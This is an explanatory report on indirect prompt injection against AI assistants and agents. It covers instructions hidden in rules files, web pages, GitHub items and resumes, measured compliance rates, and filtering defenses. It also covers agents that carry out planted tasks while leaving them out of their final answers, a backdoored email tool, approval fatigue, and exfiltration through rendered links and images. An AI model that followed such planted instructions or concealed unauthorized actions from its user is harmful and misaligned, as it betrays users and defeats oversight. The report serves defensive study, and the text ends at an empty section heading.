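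An instruction is more powerful in a rules file than on a web page because the assistant is supposed to obey the file, so the attacker does not have to make data look like a command. A programmer who reviews the file sees only harmless guidelines, while the assistant also receives the hidden text. Pillar Security's *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* adds that a poisoned file affects every later session by anyone on the team, and that its instructions often remain when another project copies the code.

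Nakibly and Babo cite tests by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which poisoned rules files and similar material took over AI coding editors with success rates of up to 84%. This is the highest rate in a controlled study, so it represents the worst case rather than the average.

### Hidden instructions in real pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and checked the matches. Counting results from two search services for internet-connected machines, they confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. In the main web crawl alone, they found about 10 instructions per million addresses.

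About 87% of all the instructions were invisible to a person. More than half (7,887) were in HTTP headers, and another 1,996 were in structured data, which websites provide for search engines and other programs. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in a browser some months later, 2,703 of these instructions were still present but hidden, 236 were visible, and most of the others had disappeared. An instruction could be hidden by several methods. The most common method recorded was low contrast between text and background (2,397 cases), followed by covering the text with another element (1,860) and placing it outside the visible area (1,802).

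Few of these instructions were meant to steal from an assistant's user, and Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to extract data. The largest group was meant to make AI systems produce garbage, often apparently to disrupt programs that collect web content. Thousands more were requests not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, or attempts to identify automated visitors. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they would miss many encoded, non-English or newly worded instructions.

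Nakibly and Babo avoided this problem by searching for hidden text of any kind. They examined 142.7 million GitHub bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, and found hidden text in 4.9 million. Most of it was notes to people or technical markers. They filtered the results with two rounds of classification by language models, a check against the projects' own templates and a manual review. This left 2,281 items in which hidden text addressed an AI system, only 43 of which were attacks.

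In the largest group, 1,519 items, projects were communicating with their own agents, for instance to stop two agents from working on the same task. Another 374 influenced what an agent wrote, such as the language of its code reviews, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves. The rate of such text in new bug reports and proposed changes rose from 7.0 per million in June 2026 to 15.4 in September, mainly because more projects were coordinating their own agents. The number of attacks showed no clear trend.

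The 43 attacks were rare, but at least 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which suggests that the attacker had studied how it worked. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets such as access tokens. Attackers typically placed the hidden text after a plausible bug report or a small correction, so that a person who looked at the item would find nothing wrong. Nakibly and Babo checked again on November 10, 2026, and found 34 of the attacks still online and intact.

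Invisible characters are prominent in demonstrations but were rare in this survey's README files. Nakibly and Babo examined two million READMEs and found suspicious invisible characters in 1,777, almost all with an innocent explanation. One contained an instruction telling AI assistants to praise a certain contributor's work and keep the instruction confidential. By comparison, 105 of the 107 projects with AI-directed text in their READMEs hid it in comments. The researchers searched bug reports and discussions only for comments, so they did not measure how common invisible characters are there.

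Nakibly and Babo also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that found hidden injections in about 1% of real resumes, or roughly 10,000 per million, far above the rates on the web or GitHub. One likely reason is that job applicants can benefit directly from a better score and know that software may read their resumes first. Academic authors have a similar incentive, and *CrackedPDFs* cites studies in which hidden text changed the scores, decisions or comments that language models produced when reviewing papers. None of these surveys covers private email or documents shared within companies, which a workplace assistant reads most.

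### How often models follow hidden text

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize web pages that contained 100 of the instructions they had found. Each model received every page in four forms, for 5,200 runs in total. The researchers counted an instruction as successful in a run if the model followed it instead of summarizing the page.

| Form of the page | What the model received | Followed the instruction | Run failed with an error |
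|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Text with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's code, including comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the instructions most often when they received the page as plain text. The researchers think this is because the page's code contains clues that a passage is hidden, such as its styling or its position inside a comment. Converting the page to plain text removes these clues but can keep the passage, which then looks like any other sentence. Small models were the most vulnerable and followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text.

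Many runs with HTML and raw responses failed because the input was too long for the model. Leaving out those failures would raise the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so they explain only a small part of the difference. The plain-text rate may even be too low, because headers are not part of the page's code. An instruction in a header would be missing from the plain text, so the model could not have followed it.

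The commercial models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs, more often than the other groups did. But in six cases, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

Nakibly and Babo tested their 43 attacks on five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played the kind of agent the attack was meant for, with imitation tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. Four models never did what the attacker wanted. The smallest and fastest, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with eight attacks (19%), though only partly with one of them. Seven of the eight targeted agents that sort new bug reports. A project may well choose a small, cheap model for this job because the agent has to run on every report.

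The safer models sometimes resisted an attack but left the task unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of 43 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave none in 16. That might satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop an agent from processing a report. The researchers tried each attack only once on each model, and zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of several percent. They also judged only the first response, so they could not see whether an attack would have succeeded over several steps.

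Both experiments used instructions that people had already planted, many of them crude. In the web survey, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all instructions. Experiments by Ye and colleagues showed that wording strongly affects success, so an attacker who tests and improves an instruction may succeed much more often than these averages. Neither experiment compared hidden and visible versions of the same instruction, so they do not show whether hiding an instruction affects how likely a model is to follow it.

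### What it costs to clean the input

An application can change or remove suspicious text before the model receives it. In D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, the page *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* does not yet link the technique to any digital objects, so defenders will not find a ready list there of what to monitor.

*Normalizing* text means replacing different forms of a character with one standard form, so that a filter searching for a word can also find it in decorative or extra-wide letters. This helps mainly against disguises meant for filters. Standard Unicode normalization leaves tag characters and many other invisible characters in place, and it does not replace a Cyrillic letter with its Latin look-alike. Its stronger forms can also damage legitimate text, for example by turning a superscript 2 in a formula into an ordinary 2.

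Removing invisible characters stops instructions written in them, but some languages and emojis need these characters. Persian and Arabic text uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep certain letters from connecting, so deleting it changes the spelling. Cisco notes that removing all tag characters can damage flag emojis. A more careful filter would allow each character where a language or emoji needs it and remove it elsewhere, but it would take more work to build and maintain.

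A filter can instead raise an alarm when it finds many such characters, and Cisco suggests doing so for more than ten tag characters. The England flag emoji uses six, so a harmless message with two of these flags would set off the alarm. Whatever its threshold, such a rule doesn't detect instructions hidden in comments or white text.

The most thorough remedy is to give the model only what the user's screen shows. Nakibly and Babo tested part of this by removing comments from the 43 attacks, and no model then complied. However, 98% of the AI-directed hidden text in their survey was not an attack, and this filter would remove all of it. Projects would lose their agents' coordination messages, their settings for AI reviewers and the notices that keep agents out of sections reserved for people.

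Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author: removing hidden text that outsiders wrote and keeping what the project's own members and programs wrote. This works on GitHub because the site records who posted each item and that person's connection to the project. It is harder to apply to a web page, and it does not help if an attacker has taken over a trusted account.

Giving an assistant only the visible page would also disadvantage people who use screen readers. Web authors add image descriptions and button labels that don't appear on the screen but that a screen reader speaks aloud. Without this text, a blind user's assistant might have less information about the page than her screen reader does. An application could let the text through, but attackers could then hide instructions in it. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in image descriptions, among other places.

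Determining what a person can see on a page is also hard. An application has to load the page, apply its styling, and check for tiny letters, low contrast and overlapping elements. The result may depend on the device. Removing the page's code is not enough and may make the problem worse, because the plain text can keep the hidden words without the code that showed they were hidden.

*PhantomLint* argues that a detector should not depend on how the attacker hid the text, because there are too many ways to hide it. It proposes looking instead for differences between what a person sees and what the model receives, which can catch hiding methods that the detector's designers had not thought of. But legitimate image descriptions are also hidden from the person and received by the model, so the application still needs a way to tell harmless hidden text from an attack.

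The hidden part of a tool definition can rarely be removed, because the model needs the full definition to use the tool. The interface could show users everything the model receives, but they would then have pages of technical text to read before connecting a tool such as a calendar.

### Instructions in plain sight

None of these remedies works against an instruction that is visible but unread. The marketing email from the competition described earlier had no invisible characters to remove, and a filter that kept only the displayed text would have kept the email's instruction. Similarly, the manager's supplier would not need to hide an instruction on page 30 of a document, because she asked for a summary to avoid reading the whole document.

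Nakibly and Babo cite a 2026 report by Guan in which instructions in the titles of proposed code changes and in comments were enough to extract credentials from three coding assistants. Anyone who opens a proposed change can see its title, so the GitHub survey, which counted only hidden text, would not include instructions placed there. Its count of 43 attacks is therefore a minimum.

Limits on what an agent can do apply to both visible and hidden instructions. Nakibly and Babo advise projects that use an agent to sort bug reports to give it no secrets and only the permissions to read reports and add labels. They also warn against letting a model's verdict open a security gate by itself, since an attacker can influence that verdict through the text the model reads.

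## Keeping an unauthorized action out of the agent's answer

Suppose the agent has followed the planted line in the supplier's document and emailed the budget. If the final response mentions the email, the manager can still call the supplier, warn her colleagues or stop using the assistant. If it doesn't, she will probably carry on as before. The agent can leave the email out even if nobody told it to deceive her, because the final response is a short answer to her request and doesn't have to cover every tool call in the trace.

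An attacker can also order the agent not to report its actions, as in the technique AI Agent (AML.T0108), which MITRE added in January 2026 and rates Demonstrated. Such an order risks exposing the attack, because a filter or an investigator can search for requests for secrecy, which nobody would expect in an ordinary email or web page.

That search can easily miss a hidden action. In August 2026, Lee and colleagues published tests of five attacks, none of which included an instruction to hide anything from the user. When one of them succeeded against the model Qwen3-235B, the agent's response still did not mention the attacker's task about four times in five.

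### The last thing the agent worked on

The agents in these tests follow ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Lee and colleagues argue that the response tends to summarize whatever the agent did last, so it describes the planted instruction if the agent finishes by carrying it out, but leaves it out if the agent returns to the user's request before answering.

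They checked this on 2,087 runs in which an existing attack had succeeded against an undefended agent. They labeled each step as work for the user or work for the attacker, then looked at what the agent did after the attacker's task. When the final response revealed that task, the run had ended right after it in 70.92% of cases, whereas when the response did not reveal it, the agent had returned to the user's task before ending in 67.70% of cases.

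In two runs, the user asked a banking agent for her total spending in March 2022. One agent also sent money to an account the attacker had named, but its response gave only the total, $1,050. The other agent also changed the user's password, and its response reported the change before giving the same total.

The pattern has many exceptions. In about 29% of the runs that revealed the attacker's task, the agent had gone back to the user's task, and in about 32% of the runs that concealed it, the agent had ended at the attacker's task. The order of the steps therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference.

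### Two rates instead of one

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which counts a run as a success if the agent carried out the injected task. Lee and colleagues divide the successes in two. The *covert success rate* (CSR) is the share of all runs in which the agent carried out the injected task and the final response did not reveal it. The *overt success rate* (OSR) is the share in which the agent carried it out and the response did reveal it. Every success falls into exactly one of these groups, so

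ASR = CSR + OSR.

All three rates are fractions of the total number of runs. Dividing CSR by ASR gives the share of successful attacks that stayed hidden, which is equally useful.

The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. It pairs user tasks with injected tasks, for a total of 949 pairs, 560 of them from the office. The researchers ran every pair on four models: Qwen3-235B, LLaMA-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. AgentDojo determined whether the injected task had succeeded. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the user's request, the attacker's goal and the final response, and had it judge whether the response revealed the injected task.

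The results for LLaMA-3.3-70B without any defense show why one rate is not enough. ChatInject, an existing attack, disguises planted text as part of the conversation, and the older "important message" attack disguises it as a note from the user. The third row is the researchers' own attack, which is designed to go unmentioned in the final response.

| Attack | ASR | CSR | OSR | Successes in 949 runs | Covert successes | Share of successes hidden |
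|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatInject | 32.14% | 2.63% | 29.51% | 305 | 25 | 8% |
| Important message | 22.02% | 11.80% | 10.22% | 209 | 112 | 54% |
| Researchers' own | 32.46% | 23.81% | 8.65% | 308 | 226 | 73% |

ChatInject had a higher ASR than "important message", with 305 successes, 96 more than the other attack. But the final response disclosed 280 of ChatInject's successes, and "important message" produced more than four times as many hidden ones. Which attack is worse depends on the harm. If the response discloses an unauthorized bank transfer, the money has still left the account, but the user can call the bank the same day. A hidden change to the user's password or calendar might go uncorrected for weeks.

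On this model, the attack that succeeded more often was hidden less often. But on Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o-mini, "important message" succeeded more often than ChatInject and was also hidden more often, so a high ASR does not predict whether the successes will be hidden.

A second benchmark, InjecAgent, gave a similar result for LLaMA-3.3-70B. ChatInject succeeded in 250 of 544 runs, and the agent's final response revealed the unauthorized action in all 250. The "Important message" attack succeeded in 200 runs, and the final response didn't mention the action in 108 of them.

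The researchers also tested whether returning to the user's task causes the concealment. They altered the existing attacks so that agents would return to the task more often, and CSR rose for every attack on every model they tried. With ChatInject on LLaMA-3.3-70B, total successes rose only from 305 to 356, but covert successes rose from 25 to 250. This is stronger evidence of causation than the analysis of the 2,087 runs, and it shows that an attacker can influence concealment without instructing the agent to hide anything.

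Whether a successful attack stays hidden also depends on the injected action. With the researchers' own attack, successes in banking tasks stayed hidden less often than those in office tasks on three of the four models. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, 51% of banking successes stayed hidden, compared with 89% of office successes. Lee and colleagues suggest that banking actions often produce confirmations, which the model may pass on to the user. They also suggest that longer responses to office tasks make a mention of the action more likely, but only the LLaMA-3.3-70B results support this.

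A user may also notice that the agent didn't do the task, a clue that CSR does not count. Agents completed fewer of their users' tasks under attack. LLaMA-3.3-70B completed 50.52% without an attack, 38.78% under "important message" and 24.66% under ChatInject. A manager who asks for a summary and gets something else may investigate, even if the response doesn't mention an email.

### What defenses leave behind

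Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with five defenses. One is a detector that blocks suspicious tool results. Three add to the text the model receives: a warning against instructions in tool results, markers around those results, and a repetition of the user's request after each result. The fifth, Task Shield, blocks any proposed tool call that doesn't seem to serve the user's task. The table shows the outcome for "important message" on Qwen3-235B.

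| Defense | ASR | CSR | Successes | Covert successes | Share of successes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.62% | 29.72% | 357 | 282 | 79% |
| Markers around tool results | 38.15% | 29.29% | 362 | 278 | 77% |
| Repeated user request | 34.25% | 28.35% | 325 | 269 | 83% |
| Warning to the model | 14.44% | 10.33% | 137 | 98 | 72% |
| Task Shield | 11.06% | 10.12% | 105 | 96 | 91% |
| Detector | 7.38% | 4.43% | 70 | 42 | 60% |

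Task Shield cut covert successes from 282 to 96 and overt ones even more sharply, from 75 to 9. A company that installs such a defense will see fewer attacks succeed, but it can also expect users to report a smaller share of those that still do. A drop in user reports would then overstate how well the defense works.

The 91% may be because Task Shield lets through calls that look like part of the user's task. A response can easily pass over such a call, and the judge was told to label a run covert if the disputed detail could plausibly belong to the user's request. As on Qwen3-235B, the hidden share rose on Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 83% to 94%. It stayed near half on GPT-4o-mini. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, only one attack succeeded against Task Shield, and that attack was covert.

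None of the five defenses is designed to make the final response more complete. They are meant to stop the injected action, and by that standard a successful attack is the same failure whether or not the agent reports it.

### How far these figures reach

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones resist injection far better, so the exact percentages are out of date, though the reason for the omissions may still hold. Each run also covered only one request. In a longer conversation, a follow-up question from the user might reveal the action. Lee and colleagues add that their results may not apply to agents that show users their reasoning.

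The CSR figures depend on GPT-4o's judgment. To check it, the researchers had two people and a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label 500 successful runs. GPT-4o labeled 198 of the runs as covert successes, compared with 201 for the people and 214 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These totals are close, but they don't show how often the labels matched on individual runs. The people also did not check every defense, so the shares in the table above depend more on GPT-4o's judgment than the undefended results do.

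The judge also had access to the attacker's goal, which a real user would not have, so "overt" means that an informed reader could find the injected task in the response. In one run labeled overt, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and the response opened with a glowing recommendation. A traveler would probably take that for advice. CSR does not count successful attacks like this one, which are visible in the response but which the user does not recognize.

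### A competition with a concealment rule

The attacks in AgentDojo are fixed texts, but Dziemian and colleagues had people compete to find new ones and made concealment part of the rules. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, a participant controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a code comment, that an agent read while working for a user.

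A program checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action. A second, prompt-based judge scored the final response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack passed only if every score exceeded 7. The judge always scored whether the response concealed the injection and the harmful action, and some scenarios also required the response to mislead the user about what the agent had done. However, seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program, so the overall success rates include some attacks that were never scored on concealment.

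The participants succeeded against every model, 8,648 times in total. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that worked mainly through tool calls were the most vulnerable (4.82%), followed by those that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%).

Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of cases, and in 53% of those its response also satisfied the second judge. For Claude Opus 4.5, the response satisfied the second judge in 23.7% of the cases where the model performed the harmful action. So even with prize money for concealment, many attacks that produced the harmful action failed the second judge's check of the response, though some may have failed on a criterion other than concealment.

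Models that were harder to hijack were not consistently more likely to disclose the harmful actions they took. Within Anthropic's family, the share of harmful runs that passed the second judge fell as resistance rose, from 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 37.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Opus 4.5. Among Amazon's models, Nova 2 Lite resisted better than Nova 1 Premier, but a larger share of its harmful runs passed (37.8% against 33.2%). A developer who trains a model to refuse planted instructions can't assume it will also disclose the ones it follows.

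Real attackers would usually do worse than the participants, who could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The rates also can't be compared with CSR in AgentDojo, because their denominator includes every failed draft a participant tried before finding a working attack.

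The researchers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Those that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none of those that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Of the attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Models from 2026 do better still, at least in tests that measure only whether the attack succeeds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to run 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents. Auto mode automatically reviews the agent's actions before they run. With it on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. With it off, the average success rate was 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded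 in 5.83% of attempts with OpenAI's comparable check and 19.03% without it.

Anthropic published these figures to promote its product, and OpenAI has since updated its check. Trajectory Labs also left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. More importantly for users, an attack counted as successful if it led to a harmful action, such as leaking data or committing fraud, regardless of the agent's final response. The 5.83% rate therefore doesn't show how many of the roughly 42 successes appeared in the agent's answer.

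### When the tool hides the action

An agent can also leave an action out of its answer because the action never appeared in its context. This happens with the poisoned tool implementations described earlier (AML.T0110.001), where the tool's code adds the hidden effect.

The backdoored email tool that MITRE cites as a real case was postmark-mcp, a package on the public JavaScript registry npm. It let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the backdoor, someone copied Postmark's code and published fifteen versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Postmark states that it had no connection with the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public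 database of software flaws, confirms the version number and the blind copies.

An agent that used this version and told the user it had sent the email gave an honest but incomplete report. A more honest model or an instruction to report every action would not have helped, because the model received no information about the extra recipient. ASR and CSR would not count the theft either, because there was no injected task for the agent to carry out.

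It is unclear how much email the attacker obtained. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day, which it calls a guess. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, giving about 300 organizations with 10 to 50 emails a day each. The Hacker News (2025) counted 1,643 downloads in total. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to September 17, 2025, nine days before OSV published its entry. That makes the months of silent copying that Koi warns about unlikely, at least before the discovery.

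The developer deleted the package from npm, but copying could continue because, as Koi points out, the deletion did not remove the package from machines where people had already installed it. Postmark and Koi both advise users to check their email logs, which can show the extra recipient because the poisoned tool does not write them.

### Summaries written by software

If an agent's own account can omit actions, a product can use ordinary code to produce a second account from the recorded tool calls. The manager would then see the model's summary of the document and, below it, a line stating that the agent had sent one email to the supplier's address with the budget attached. A planted instruction can't make the model omit that line, because the model doesn't write it.

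Users seem to want something like a list of the agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that they understand agents mainly through what they can see, and that they care whether they can work out afterward what happened. The study did not test whether a list of actions helps people spot an attack.

Such a list would work best against an action that looks out of place, such as an email to a supplier when the manager asked only for a summary. Many of the competition's harmful actions would not stand out, because Dziemian and colleagues chose ones related to what the agent was already doing. In the contract deadline case, the list would show that the agent had marked some emails as read, which is normal when sorting a mailbox. The user would have to open those emails to discover that one of them mattered.

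The list could also grow as long as the histories that people already fail to inspect. A designer can shorten it by leaving out steps that only read data, but then it won't show that the agent opened a confidential file. If a tool is poisoned, a list based on tool calls repeats the agent's mistake and makes it look more official. For each email sent through postmark-mcp, the list would have shown only the intended recipient, and the software would have needed the mail server's records to show the blind copy.

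*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic applies the same idea to a model that reviews its coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous action was safe. It also doesn't receive tool results, where planted instructions arrive. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

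In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who saw the action would know at once whether she had agreed to it.

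### Whether people read what they approve

A product can ask the user to approve an action before it runs. The agent's final answer then matters less, because the user has already seen the action. This protection depends on how closely the user reads the request, and several studies suggest that people give such requests little attention.

In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, it reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone don't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

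Anthropic also ran a direct test in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that was set not to run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it let through.

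The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. The decline fits the approval fatigue described earlier.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people with no background in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and the third wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

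The participants who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. Of the roughly 245 unrequested actions they faced, 148 went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved. The group asked to approve or reject every action blocked a share about 20 percentage points higher. The requests described each action without recommending approval, so deceptive wording cannot explain the result.

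Even so, Yan's participants refused far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in the simulated day were unwanted, while the testers met one dangerous command among many safe ones. A real injection is more like the testers' situation. Yan's participants also read descriptions of everyday consequences, which are easier to judge than a line of code. Neither study used a planted instruction, and in Yan's the agent overstepped on its own.

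In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary work, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognize risks from AI. Technical experts did worse than others in some tasks. The researchers attribute this to experts trusting the agent's process and paying less attention to its content.

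These results make "overt success" look less reassuring. If few people recognize an attack while working with the agent, a mention in the final response often gives the user only a chance to notice. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased trust in the agent, because users took them as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check.

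Approval can also fail however carefully the user reads the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work by Wang (2026) showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system executes. This would have happened to anyone who approved an email through postmark-mcp.

When a tool does what its call says, the evidence supports making a few specific approval requests rather than constant ones. Before the agent sent the budget outside the company, the manager would see the supplier's address and the file name, both taken from the tool call itself. She could check them in seconds if she had not already clicked through fifty other requests that day.

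## Misleading the user through the answer itself

An approval request can stop an agent's action, but an attacker may not need the agent to act. If the assistant's summary of the supplier's document states that payments should go to a new bank account, the manager may change the payment details herself. The trace would then show no unrequested tool call.

MITRE covers misleading the user through the answer itself under LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067), in which an attacker's prompt changes parts of the answer so that the user trusts it. The user reads the attacker's message in full but takes it for the assistant's own. This differs from an agent leaving an email out of its answer, where the user doesn't learn about the action.

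### The parts of an answer that users trust

MITRE's description of the technique starts with the wording of the answer, which an attacker can manipulate. An assistant writes everything in the same fluent style, so a claim from a stranger's badly written email can read like the rest of the summary. The attacker can also manipulate links, the follow-up actions that many products suggest below an answer, and the metadata of retrieved documents, such as a title, author or date. A recent date could make a false price list look current. MITRE covers citations in a separate sub-technique. As with prompt obfuscation, the D3FEND page for this technique, MITRE's *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, lists nothing yet for a defender to monitor.

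In August 2024, the security company Zenity combined several of these manipulations in an exercise against Microsoft 365 Copilot (MITRE case study AML.CS0026). Copilot added the emails a user received to the documents it searched. Zenity's researchers sent an email written to match questions about a certain company's bank details, but with the attacker's account number. It also contained instructions for Copilot to ignore all other sources and cite this email in its usual format. An employee who asked for the bank details before making a transfer would get the wrong account number with a normal-looking reference beside it. Microsoft responded that it was investigating and improving its protections.

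### Which false citations a reader would catch

MITRE names three variants of citation manipulation: giving the wrong source, inventing a source, and correctly citing a source whose content the attacker supplied. They differ in how easily a user can detect them by checking the citation.

An invented source is the easiest to catch, because the link is dead or a search finds nothing. However, it is weak evidence of an attack, since models also invent sources without an attacker's involvement. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 31 of the 75 who used AI tools said they encountered invented citations often or very often. Attackers can also exploit these inventions. ATLAS lists techniques for finding out which web addresses or software packages a model tends to invent (AML.T0062) and then publishing something under those names (AML.T0060), so that a link that would have been dead leads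 to the attacker's content.

A wrong source takes more effort to detect. The page exists and may even be on the right subject, so a reader who only checks that the link works won't notice the error. To catch it, she has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer, and she may give up if the source is a 60-page contract.

Checking the citation does not help if the attacker wrote the cited source, because the source will match what the assistant claimed. In Zenity's exercise, the account number in the answer matched the one in the email. The employee could have noticed an unfamiliar sender or strange instructions, but only by checking who wrote the email as well as whether it supported the answer. Comparing the number with an earlier invoice is more reliable.

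### How displaying an answer can send data out

In LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), a technique MITRE files under Exfiltration, the answer contains private data that the user doesn't see. The technique relies on *Markdown*, a simple notation that models use for headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes the image's web address, and the user's program fetches the image from there. A web address can include extra text, so an attacker can plant an instruction for the model to put private data in it.

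| Stage | What happens | How a defender can block it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the answer | It includes the notation for an image, with private data in the address | A filter removes images or suspicious addresses from the output |
| The application formats the answer | It turns the notation into an image on the page | The application shows no remote images, or only those from approved sites |
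| The browser loads the image | It requests the address, including the private data, from the attacker's server | A *content security policy*, a list of sites that the page may contact, forbids the request |
| The server receives the request | The attacker reads the data in the address | It is too late to prevent the leak, though network logs may record it |

The user may see a small picture, a broken image icon or nothing unusual, and doesn't have to click anything. The private data is in the text that the model produced, though the user can't see it. A filter can find the data by checking this text before the application formats it.

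A list of approved sites works only if attackers can't use those sites. In 2023, the security blog Embrace the Red showed that a shared Google Doc could make Bard, then Google's assistant, send out the user's conversation in an image address. Google's content security policy allowed the request because the program receiving it ran on Google Apps Script, a service on a Google-owned domain where outsiders can host code. According to MITRE, Google fixed the flaw but kept the policy and still let Bard show images, so it may now filter the data in addresses.

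### The Slack AI case

Slack is a workplace messaging service, and Slack AI answers questions about its messages. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use Slack AI to steal an API key, a secret code that lets a program use an online service. MITRE lists the exercise as case study AML.CS0035. The table is based on PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*.

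| What happened | What the victim saw |
|---|---|
| She saved her API key in a private channel with no other members | Her own message |
| The attacker, who had an ordinary account in the same workspace, created a public channel and posted a message there that would match a search for the key | Nothing, unless she searched for that channel |
| She asked Slack AI for her key, and it retrieved both messages | Her own question |
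| The model followed the attacker's message and put her key into the address of a link | An error message with a link for logging in again, and a citation of her own private channel |
| She clicked the link, and her browser sent the key to the attacker's server | Whatever page the attacker chose to show |

The attacker never had access to the private channel and did not need to know the key. Slack AI could read the key because the victim could. Slack AI also searched public channels that she hadn't joined, so she had no reason to know that the attacker's channel existed.

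Each part of the answer looked ordinary. People regularly see error messages that ask them to log in again, and this one appeared in the company's own messaging program. The link displayed only its label, so the victim would have had to hover over it to see the unfamiliar address containing her key. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, notes that the data leaves only when the user clicks. The victim could therefore have stopped the theft by not clicking, whereas an image could have sent the key without a click.

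The citation was more misleading than any of MITRE's three variants. It pointed to a real message from the victim that contained the key, but it omitted the attacker's message that had shaped the answer. Checking the citation would have reassured her. PromptArmor adds that the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results, so she was unlikely to find it by searching.

The attacker probably did not cause the omission deliberately. In a second demonstration, the victim asked for a summary of her manager's messages and received a plain phishing link, and Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random. This may explain why MITRE's eight-step record of the case includes LLM Response Rendering but not LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation, although the disguised link fits the description of the latter. The record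 contains no Defense Evasion step.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on August 14. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that any member of a workspace can search public channels by design. The point about public channels was true of the attacker's message but did not address the private key. PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack announced a patch the next day, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

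### False account alerts in ChatGPT summaries

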